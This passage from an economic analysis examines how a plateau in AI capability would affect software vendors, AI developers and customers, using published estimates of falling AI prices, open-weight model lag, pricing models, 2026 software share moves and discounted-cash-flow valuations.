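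The slowest estimates come from list prices across the whole market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. They didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices per token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Flagship prices showed almost no trend.

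These results conflict less than they seem to, because Roodman and Bye followed a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu followed the whole market, including models few careful buyers would choose.

Zhu and Zhang's team agree that developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. In Zhu's data, existing models got only 7% cheaper a year, and nearly all of the price decline came from new models that offered more ability for similar money. If AI stopped improving, prices would keep falling only if developers kept releasing models that were no better but cheaper to run, or started cutting the prices of old ones.

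Another reason for caution is that vendors pay for completed tasks, and Zhu couldn't establish that the price of those tasks had fallen, though his data on this were thin. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira similarly noted that finished work also needs retries, checks and somebody to approve it. Another reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors are subsidising today's prices by covering AI companies' losses. If a plateau drove those investors away, some prices might rise before they fell.

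### How soon everyone would have the same model

Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. Companies that sell the same model can compete only on price, speed and service, so the price of access tends towards the cost of running the model plus a normal return. The owner of a closed model can charge more as long as it is better than the open-weight ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured that lead in days by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finding when a public closed model had first reached it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

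The lag may be longer than Raschka's three months. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

If the leaders stopped in December 2026 and open-weight developers kept up their pace, they would therefore catch up with Fable 5.2 in roughly three to ten months. Matching the leaders' unreleased models would take longer. Open-weight developers could also stall before catching up if a shortage of money or data had stopped the leaders.

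Something like this happened on a small scale two years ago, when an open model nearly matched a leading closed one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a combined scale in December 2024, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap between open and closed models to the following month, when OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely improved for almost two years. The gap later widened again. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. In a plateau, closed models would stop doing that, and open ones could catch up.

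Zhang and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how sales of open-weight models would change if they caught up with the best models. On OpenRouter, an advantage of one standard deviation in ability multiplies a model's share about fifteenfold, and the best models improve by about one standard deviation a year. Closing a three-month gap would therefore roughly double the appeal of open-weight models. In the spring of 2026, free models and small alternatives, which the researchers treat as the open-weight option, had 19% of the market. Doubling their appeal would raise that to about 32% if prices stayed the same.

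Closed developers would still have two-thirds of the sales, but little reason to expect a higher price. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat than they look, because closed models of a given ability also keep getting cheaper. Lower prices would help closed developers keep their customers but not their profit margins, which software vendors would hope to see fall.

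### What cheaper AI would do for a $50 seat

The planning tool from the earlier examples sells for $50 a month per person and costs $10 to serve, a gross margin of 80%. If the vendor adds AI without raising the price, and each person uses it for 200 tasks a month that cost the vendor $0.10 each, the cost per person rises by $20 a month. Gross profit then falls from $40 to $20, and the margin from 80% to 40%.

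If the price of those tasks then halves every year, the $20 falls to $2.50 after three years. The seat then costs $12.50 to serve, and the margin is back to 75%. The table shows the same calculation with the published rates.

| Rate of decline | Price fall per year | Monthly AI cost per seat after three years | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 92% | $0.01 | 80% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 80–90% | $0.02–0.16 | 80% |
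| Zhang and colleagues | 71% | $0.49 | 79% |
| The example | 50% | $2.50 | 75% |
| Du, cheap models | 47% | $3.02 | 74% |
| Zhu | 40% | $4.33 | 71% |
| Du, mid-priced models | 36% | $5.23 | 70% |
| No decline | 0% | $20.00 | 40% |

This vendor's margin depends little on which researchers are right about how fast AI gets cheaper. Its remaining AI cost is several hundred times higher at the slowest published rate than at the fastest, but its margin is only ten percentage points lower, because once AI costs less than $5 a seat there is little left to save.

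The same stall might end improvements in efficiency. If methods stopped getting better and only chips improved, giving 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, the $20 would fall to about $6 and the margin would recover to 68%. If chips stopped improving too, competition between AI developers could still cut the price. Zhang and colleagues use gross margins of 40% to 80% for developers, so tasks sold for $20 cost between $4 and $12 to run. If the price fell to that cost, the software vendor's margin would be between 56% and 72%.

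The vendor could get the first halving in AI prices without waiting for a plateau. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. An independent tester scored it 55 and Opus 58. If Kimi needed as many tokens per task as Opus, switching would raise the vendor's margin from 40% to 60%.

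Heavier use could cancel the saving. After three halvings, each task would cost an eighth as much, so if each person ran eight times as many, the cost would be $20 again. That is 1,600 tasks a month, or about 80 per working day, which is a lot for a person to start by hand but not for an agent that runs in the background.

If AI kept improving instead, the vendor might never recover its earlier margin. Customers would see a better model in a rival's product and expect the same. If each new model cost as much per task as the one it replaced, AI would still cost the vendor $20 and the margin would stay at 40%.

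Even that could be optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest frontier models on a benchmark rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. If the cost tripled, the $20 would become $60 after one year, more than the customer pays for the seat. Before long, the vendor would raise its price, limit how much each person could use, or keep the newest model for the few tasks that need it.

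### Charging by the person, the task or the result

Under a flat price per seat, the vendor pays for heavy use. A user who ran 1,000 tasks a month at $0.10 each would cost the vendor $110 to serve but still pay $50. Vendors have responded by charging more for seats with AI, charging for each use, or charging only when the AI succeeds.

Salesforce has tried several ways of charging for AI. It launched its AI agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, then added a price of $0.10 per action in 2025. It also charges more for ordinary seats that include AI. Intercom, which makes customer-support software, introduced an agent called Fin in 2023 and charged $0.99 for each conversation it resolved.

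If AI got cheaper but no more capable, how quickly vendors passed on the savings would depend on how they charge. A customer who pays by the seat can't see what the AI costs, so the vendor could keep the savings until the contract came up for renewal. A price per action is easier to challenge, because the customer can compare it with what AI developers charge for the underlying model.

Charging for results would be the most profitable pricing method at first. If resolving a conversation cost $0.40 today and $0.05 in three years, a vendor that still charged $0.99 would raise its margin from 60% to 95%. But a resolved conversation is nearly the same product whoever sells it. Once several vendors had equally capable agents, a customer could ask each of them for a lower price.

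It is still hard to tell from company accounts how profitable AI is in business software. Salesforce's agents bring in $1.5 billion a year, equal to about 4% of the company's total revenue of $37.9 billion in the year to January 2025. If the agents earned a gross margin of 40% instead of 80%, the whole company's margin would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, a change that could easily have other causes. But in 2025 Microsoft, which runs a great deal of AI for its customers, blamed the cost of AI infrastructure for a decline in the gross margin of its cloud business to a little under 70%.

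### What AI developers would do

AI developers now depend on releasing better models. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from other companies. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so models sold under long contracts surely lose share more slowly. Price competition accounted for almost none of the loss. The team's main estimate is that a 10% price cut wins a typical model only about 7% more share, which would reduce its revenue, though they acknowledge that this probably understates buyers' sensitivity to price.

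In a plateau, a developer's most obvious saving would be on research. OpenAI's costs are about twice its revenue. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and only $2 billion on serving users. If the split is still similar, a company that stopped developing better models could get much closer to a profit.

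But no developer would want to stop research first. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a developer that released nothing new while its rivals kept improving would lose about 87% of its share in a year. Nobody could be sure that a plateau had begun, let alone that it would last, so developers would probably cut research gradually and shift the remaining research towards making models cheaper. Those cuts would make the plateau more likely to continue.

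The best argument for AI developers as winners is that their models would stop going out of date. Suppose a model earns R a year, its revenue shrinks at a steady rate d, and investors discount future money at a rate r. The revenue is then worth

V = R / (r + d)

At a discount rate of 10%, a model that kept its price and customers forever would be worth ten years of its starting revenue. Zhang and colleagues estimate that today's frontier models are worth about 0.4 years of starting revenue in a market that isn't growing.

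Falling prices would erase most of this gain. If the price fell 71% a year and customers didn't buy more, d would be 1.24 and the model would be worth nine months of revenue. If customers doubled their use every year, it would be worth about a year and a half of revenue, which is more than five months but far less than ten years.

Developers might be able to slow the fall in prices, because customers don't always look for a better deal. On OpenRouter, a frontier model loses half its share of programming in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, but its share of translation doesn't decline. Perhaps people who translate text already have a model that is good enough and see no reason to switch. In a plateau, many more customers would be in that position. Developers could also charge for things other than ability, such as speed. Moonshot charges twice as much for a version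 of Kimi that runs two to three times faster.

AI developers could also sell finished software, and OpenAI's app builder and Anthropic's deal with Salesforce are steps in that direction. Developers have a cost advantage because they pay only the running cost of their own AI. In the $50 example, tasks that cost the vendor $20 might cost the developer $4 to $12.

A plateau would erode that advantage, since the price the vendor pays for AI would also move towards running cost. If AI cost the vendor only $2.50 a seat, even a developer that ran it for nothing would save just $2.50 a seat by comparison. The developer would still have hundreds of millions of users and a well-known name, but these help less in selling payroll software than a good record with auditors. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to move into applications early in a plateau, while their AI still cost them much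 less than it cost anyone else.

### Incumbents, newcomers and customers

After three flat years, the $50 seat costs $12.50 to serve and earns the incumbent $37.50. A rival with the same costs that accepts a 50% margin can charge $25. If the incumbent matches that price, it earns only $12.50 a seat, so it is better off keeping the price at $50 unless more than two-thirds of its customers would leave.

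This arithmetic favours incumbents whose customers find it hard to switch. An accounting vendor might lose 5% of its customers a year to cheaper rivals and still have about 60% of them after a decade, all paying the old price. It could also offer private discounts to customers who were about to leave and keep charging the others $50.

The incumbent's high price would create an opening for newcomers like the $10 million startups mentioned earlier. At $25 a seat, a newcomer with 50,000 seats would make a gross profit of $7.5 million a year. It would have no existing customers paying $50, so it would lose no existing revenue by charging less. It would also have no old code to slow it down.

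Each newcomer would have to compete with other startups that can buy the same AI and raise the same $10 million. If five of them shared those 50,000 seats, each would make $1.5 million a year and take nearly seven years to recover its investment, not counting the cost of salespeople. The winners would probably be the few that signed up customers early and, like the established companies, became hard to leave.

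Customers would benefit from price competition between vendors. If the incumbent matched the newcomer's $25, customers would save $25 a seat, more than the $17.50 by which AI had become cheaper. Even without a rival vendor, a firm with competent engineers could threaten to build its own software and bargain for a price close to what that would cost. The cheapest in-house version in the earlier comparison cost $325,000 over five years, or about $27 a seat each month.

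Past innovations also suggest that customers would get most of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the benefit of their innovations since 1948, and that buyers had received nearly all the rest. His figure covers the whole economy, and software companies with locked-in customers have done better than most. But those companies usually had something their rivals couldn't buy, and in a plateau their rivals could buy the same AI.

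Companies that buy software might not keep the money either. If a supermarket chain pays less for its scheduling software, its competitors will too, and sooner or later one of them will use the saving to cut its prices.

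## What would a plateau be worth to a software company, and how should it plan without knowing?

If competition passed most of the savings from cheaper AI on to customers, a plateau would help a software company mainly by making its later revenue safer. But ten safe years would secure less than half the value of a typical growing software company. Software shares can also rise without a plateau. They recovered strongly in the summer of 2026 while AI kept improving.

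### Software shares in 2026

The S&P software index dropped about 20% in February, according to Jacobides and Puntoni. It fell more than 26% in total from late January to a low in April, according to the Reuters report *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026).

Shares were low again in the summer. 财联社's *美股软件板块也将迎来“业绩大考” 夏季狂飙能否延续？* (2026), a Chinese news agency's report, describes a low on 23 July, when software and services were down 22% for the year. Only two sectors of the S&P 500 had done worse. A month later they had risen 24%. (Jose dates the start of the recovery to late June, so the two accounts differ on when shares turned.)

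The third quarter was the software index's best since the spring of 2020. On 6 October the index reached its highest level since November 2025 and was up 5% for the year. A week later, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* that one software fund had gained 41% since April.

The autumn sell-off in AI shares then spread to software. On 5 November Palantir fell 10% and CrowdStrike 9%, while the year's weakest software shares barely moved (Moadel, *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%*, 2026). On 17 November IGV, a widely followed fund of software shares, fell to its lowest level in more than three months (每日经济新闻, *美国软件公司股价下跌，赛富时下跌5.7%*, 2026). That erased its gains since mid-August, though it was probably still above its July low. Three days later the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and the Nasdaq fell below its level at the start of the year (Associated Press, *S&P 500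 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026).

Software shares were still under pressure in early December. Kiplinger's *Dow Snaps Winning Streak as Salesforce, Nvidia Tumble* reports that on 3 December a BofA Securities analyst cut his price target for Salesforce from $285 to $265 because valuations across the software industry had fallen.

### What the recovery shows

Software shares recovered even though AI kept improving. Between June and September, the top score among Anthropic's released models rose 7.5 points on the company's version of Epoch's index, more than the plateau defined earlier allows in ten years. Software shares had their best quarter in six years over almost the same months.

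Higher profit forecasts explain only part of the recovery. Analysts raised their forecasts for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in October. But across 49 software companies, the median share price rose 45% from late June to early October, while median expected earnings per share rose only 8%, according to a research note summarised by the Chinese site 中财网. The median price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by a year's earnings per share, rose 32%. Most of the rise in share prices therefore came from investors paying more for the same profits, presumably because they were less worried about later profits.

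They may have been right, but their evidence was thin. 财联社 quotes Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities as saying that company results let investors see directly whether AI is disrupting software, and that he saw no slower growth or squeezed margins so far. Results can't show this so directly, because multi-year contracts delay any loss of revenue. Rebecca Wettemann, head of the research firm Valoir, told Reuters only that the damage hadn't come "anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street expected.

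Investors also misjudged a whole branch of the industry, cybersecurity. They first expected better AI to hurt these companies, then decided it would help them. Oliver Wyman's *Surviving and thriving in the AI-driven SaaS landscape*, a consultancy's guide for investors, says cybersecurity shares fell in February after Anthropic launched a security tool, even though it wasn't clear how the tool would hurt the companies. By late November, an analyst told MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) that investors now saw security companies as a "critical requirement for AI adoption". On 3 December, Palo Alto Networks rose 14.2% on fears that AI could soon attack current encryption.

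Investors seemed to trade in the summer as if software companies would benefit from a plateau, but they may have had another reason. Many had bought chip shares and bet against software shares, and in the month after 23 July that trade reversed. Software shares rose 19% on one index while chip shares fell 4.9%. Traders who abandon such a bet have to sell chip shares and buy back software shares, whatever they think about the future of AI.

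November offers a slightly better test. Investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending, and a shortage of money would make a slowdown in AI more likely. If investors thought a slowdown would save software companies, software shares should have held up. The weakest software shares did hold up on 5 November, but on 17 November Salesforce fell 9.45% and ServiceNow fell 6.51%. Baystreet.ca's *What Software Stocks Like CRM, INTU, and NOW Plunged* blames Anthropic's upcoming IPO. If that is right, investors were still more afraid of a well-funded Anthropic than hopeful about a slowdown, though it is hard to know why shares fell on any single day.

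### What ten safe years are worth

Investors often value a company by its discounted cash flow. They forecast how much cash it will produce each year, then reduce each amount to allow for the wait and the risk. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 a year from now is worth $100 today, and so is $121 two years from now.

Suppose a software company produces $100 million of cash in its first year. Its cash grows 8% a year until year 10 and 3% a year after that. Its value today, in millions of dollars, is

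V = 100/1.10 + (100 × 1.08)/1.10² + … + (100 × 1.08⁹)/1.10¹⁰ + T/1.10¹⁰

T is the terminal value, measured at the end of year 10. Cash that grows 3% a year forever is worth the first year's cash divided by (0.10 − 0.03). Year 11 brings in $205.9 million, so T is about $2,941 million, or $1,134 million discounted to today. The first ten years are worth $838 million, which brings the total to $1,972 million.

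A guarantee that AI would not affect this company for ten years would therefore secure only about 42% of its value. The rest depends on what happens after 2036. This is a problem for the argument that TBPN Digest attached to Gerstner's remarks, because the profits that investors find too hard to estimate are mostly the later ones.

If AI does ruin the company, and its cash falls 20% a year from year 4, the company is worth about $502 million. The table also shows two cases in between.

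| What happens | Value today |
|---|---|
| The company is safe for good | $1,972m |
| It is safe for ten years, then cash falls 20% a year | $1,044m |
| AI has stopped, but each year after the first there is a 15% chance that it starts improving again | $949m |
| AI keeps improving, and cash falls 20% a year from year 4 | $502m |

(In the third case, once AI starts improving again, cash grows for three more years and then falls 20% a year, as in the last case.)

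The third row is the most realistic version of a plateau, because everyone agrees that AI has stopped improving but can't rule out that it will start again. The company is worth nearly twice as much as in the last row, but less than half as much as one that is permanently safe. If the yearly chance of a restart were 5% instead of 15%, the company would be worth about $1,344 million.

The same arithmetic can turn a share price into a rough probability. If investors once took the company's safety for granted and its shares have since halved, they now value it at $986 million. Suppose they consider only two outcomes, safe for good and ruined from year 4. If p is the chance of the safe one, then

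p × 1,972 + (1 − p) × 502 = 986

and p is about 33%. The software index's fall of 26% would imply 65%. In August, Salesforce's shares were about 40% below their high, according to Henriques and colleagues, which would imply 46%.

Even a doomed company is worth buying if the price is low enough. A buyer who paid $400 million for the company in the example would make money even in the worst case, by collecting its dwindling cash flow. In August there were unconfirmed reports that the investment firm Silver Lake was in talks to buy Workday. Martin took this as a sign that the market didn't expect the worst, but a low enough price could attract even a buyer who did.

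A plateau is also too unlikely to add much to a company's value today. At a 4% chance, the top of the range estimated earlier, it would add at most $59 million to the example company, or 3% of what the company would be worth if it were safe. That figure assumes a plateau would make the company safe for good and that the company would be ruined without one. If the plateau protected it for only ten years, the gain would be about $22 million.

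### What the model leaves out

Some companies gain from better AI. If it made the company's cash grow 15% a year for ten years instead of 8%, the company would be worth about $3,115 million, so a permanent plateau could cost it more than a billion dollars. A company choosing between the safety of a permanent plateau and the gamble of continued progress should prefer the gamble if it thinks its chance of being a winner is above 56%. Snowflake might be one such company. An analyst at the brokerage StoneX told MarketWatch that Snowflake's investors now ask whether AI can keep "raising the company's growth ceiling", rather than whether demand for AI is real.

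The safe case may be too generous, because customers would still cut seats if AI stopped improving. If those cuts held cash growth to 3% a year from the start, the company would be worth $1,429 million, or 28% less.

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to AI. If the discount rate rose from 10% to 11%, the safe company would lose about 14% of its value. In early December, traders put a 96% probability on a quarter-point rise in American interest rates the following week. Someone who attributed the whole fall in software shares to fear of AI would overestimate that fear.

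Debt also changes the calculation. Suppose the company in the example owes $600 million. Its shares would be worth $1,372 million if it were safe and nothing if it were ruined. If the share price halved, that would imply a 50% chance of safety instead of 33%. Oliver Wyman thinks that some software companies may have borrowed too much against their subscription revenue, and that lenders now ask harder questions about how long that revenue will last. A company that has borrowed too much may not be able to wait to see how AI develops, because its loans could fall due first.

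### Decisions that can't wait

Software companies have to sign contracts, set prices and hire people before anyone knows whether AI will keep improving. The table gives a judgement of how six common choices would turn out if AI plateaued, if it kept improving, or if it kept improving but most companies couldn't use the best models.

| Choice | Plateau | Continued progress | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
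| Longer contracts at a small discount | Small loss, since most customers would have stayed | Delays the loss of customers by a few years | Small loss, unless a company with better AI sells a rival product |
| A fixed fee, a lower price per seat and a charge for AI use | Steadier income, less growth | Softens the loss of seats and covers heavy use | Much as in a plateau |
| Two or more AI suppliers | Stronger bargaining over price | Quick moves to the newest leader | A fallback if one model disappears |
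| Its own agents | Useful for years, but rivals' agents are as good | Parts built around a weak model go out of date | Useful, but companies with better AI may outdo them |
| Letting customers' agents use its data | Loses some seats sooner than necessary | Gives customers less reason to leave | Loses seats, and approved AI developers gain influence |
| Fewer new programmers, more specialists | Possible shortage of engineers | Less risk of overstaffing | A more serious shortage |

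Using a second AI supplier is the easiest choice to recommend. In June the US government briefly shut off Fable, and any product that relied on it alone would have lost its AI features until access returned. If AI keeps improving, the supplier with the best model will keep changing. If it stops, a software company that can switch suppliers will benefit from falling prices sooner. Jacobides and Puntoni found that executives expected companies to resist depending wholly on one AI supplier. The main drawback is the extra testing, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. A company that keeps a set of its own customers' tasks, with the right answers, can test a new model quickly.

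Longer contracts protect a vendor against losing customers, at a small cost. Suppose the maker of the planning tool from the earlier examples offers a customer five years at 10% off its usual $120,000 a year. The vendor would collect $540,000. If the customer instead renewed yearly at full price, with an 80% chance of renewing each time, the vendor could expect about $403,000, so the long contract gains it $137,000. If the chance of renewing were 97%, the vendor could expect about $565,000, and the long contract would cost it $25,000. The gain will be smaller in practice, because customers who are thinking of leaving are the least likely to sign for five years. The contract also has to fix the number of seats, or the customer can stay and still pay for fewer.

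Salesforce seems to be taking this precaution. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts on 2 December that it had lengthened contracts of every type, for every kind of customer, and called the seats that customers buy for their employees "durable" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). The two statements are slightly at odds, since a company that was sure customers would keep their seats would have less need to lock them in.

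The contracted revenue that a company expects to recognise in the next 12 months is a better guide to demand, because longer contracts don't inflate it. Salesforce forecast 9% growth in this measure for the following quarter, while Wall Street had expected 11%. Its shares fell more than 10% after hours, then closed the next day down 4.9%.

Long contracts only postpone the damage. In the valuation example, if the ruinous fall in cash began in year 6 instead of year 4, the company would be worth $664 million instead of $502 million, about a third more. It would also have two more years to change the product.

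A vendor can protect itself by making its pricing depend less on seats. Suppose the planning tool cost $60,000 a year plus $25 a seat each month. A customer with 200 seats would still pay $120,000. If agents reduced its seats to 80, it would pay $84,000, compared with $48,000 under the old price. But if it grew to 300 seats, it would pay $150,000 instead of $180,000, so a vendor whose customers are hiring fast would give up substantial revenue. A customer that has just lost most of its users will also ask why it still pays the fixed fee, so the arrangement may not last past the next renewal. A separate charge for AI use is easier to defend, and it protects the vendor's margin if a few customers run agents all day.

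Building agents is a bigger gamble. Salesforce built its own and also completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a customer-service startup, in the autumn quarter. It later agreed to buy Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion. Together the two deals cost about four times the annual recurring revenue that Salesforce's own agents were earning by August. Oliver Wyman gives Cresta as an example of how agents weaken the link between a customer's headcount and a vendor's revenue, so Salesforce was partly buying a product that could reduce its own seat sales. That makes sense if another company would have sold those agents anyway.

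How much of that money Salesforce keeps depends on what it bought. If AI keeps improving, software written to make up for a model's weaknesses will lose its value, because the next model won't need it. Customers, records of how they handle exceptions, and tests that check whether a refund went through should keep their value longer. A small vendor could build up those assets first, rent the rest, and have something useful in all three futures.

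Opening data to other companies' agents is harder to judge. On 2 December Salesforce launched ChatGPTforce, which lets people use their Salesforce data from inside ChatGPT, after similar links with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Its chief product marketing officer, Desiree Motamedi, stressed that a company's existing permissions, workflows and controls carry over. Jacobides and Puntoni expect companies to compete for three positions: coordinating the agents, holding privileged data and reaching people in their daily work. Salesforce is keeping the data but giving up some of its direct contact with people in their daily work. If salespeople spend their day in ChatGPT, OpenAI may one day offer them a database to replace Salesforce's.

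Refusing access to outside agents is probably worse if AI keeps improving, because a customer that can't use its preferred agent has a reason to move its records elsewhere. In a plateau, a vendor might do better to grant access slowly and keep more of its seats. The compromise is to charge for outside agents' use, so that the vendor still earns something when an agent replaces a person. This works only if customers can't easily get the same data out for free.

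Hiring decisions depend most on how AI develops. If AI keeps improving, hiring many junior programmers could be a costly mistake. If it stops, a company would need engineers for a decade to fit today's AI into its product, and engineers would be in demand everywhere. Under restricted access, a shortage of engineers would hurt even more, because companies with better models would need fewer of them to do the same work. Snowflake's headcount freeze is at least easy to reverse. People who know a field well, such as hospital billing or clinical trials, look like safer hires in any case. Several executives told Jacobides and Puntoni that this kind of knowledge is becoming more valuable than knowing one standard process for every industry.

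A vendor can also reduce its risk by staggering when its contracts expire. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Reuters that the real test for software shares could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat. A vendor whose largest contracts all expire then might have to negotiate from a weak position, so it could start moving some of those dates now.
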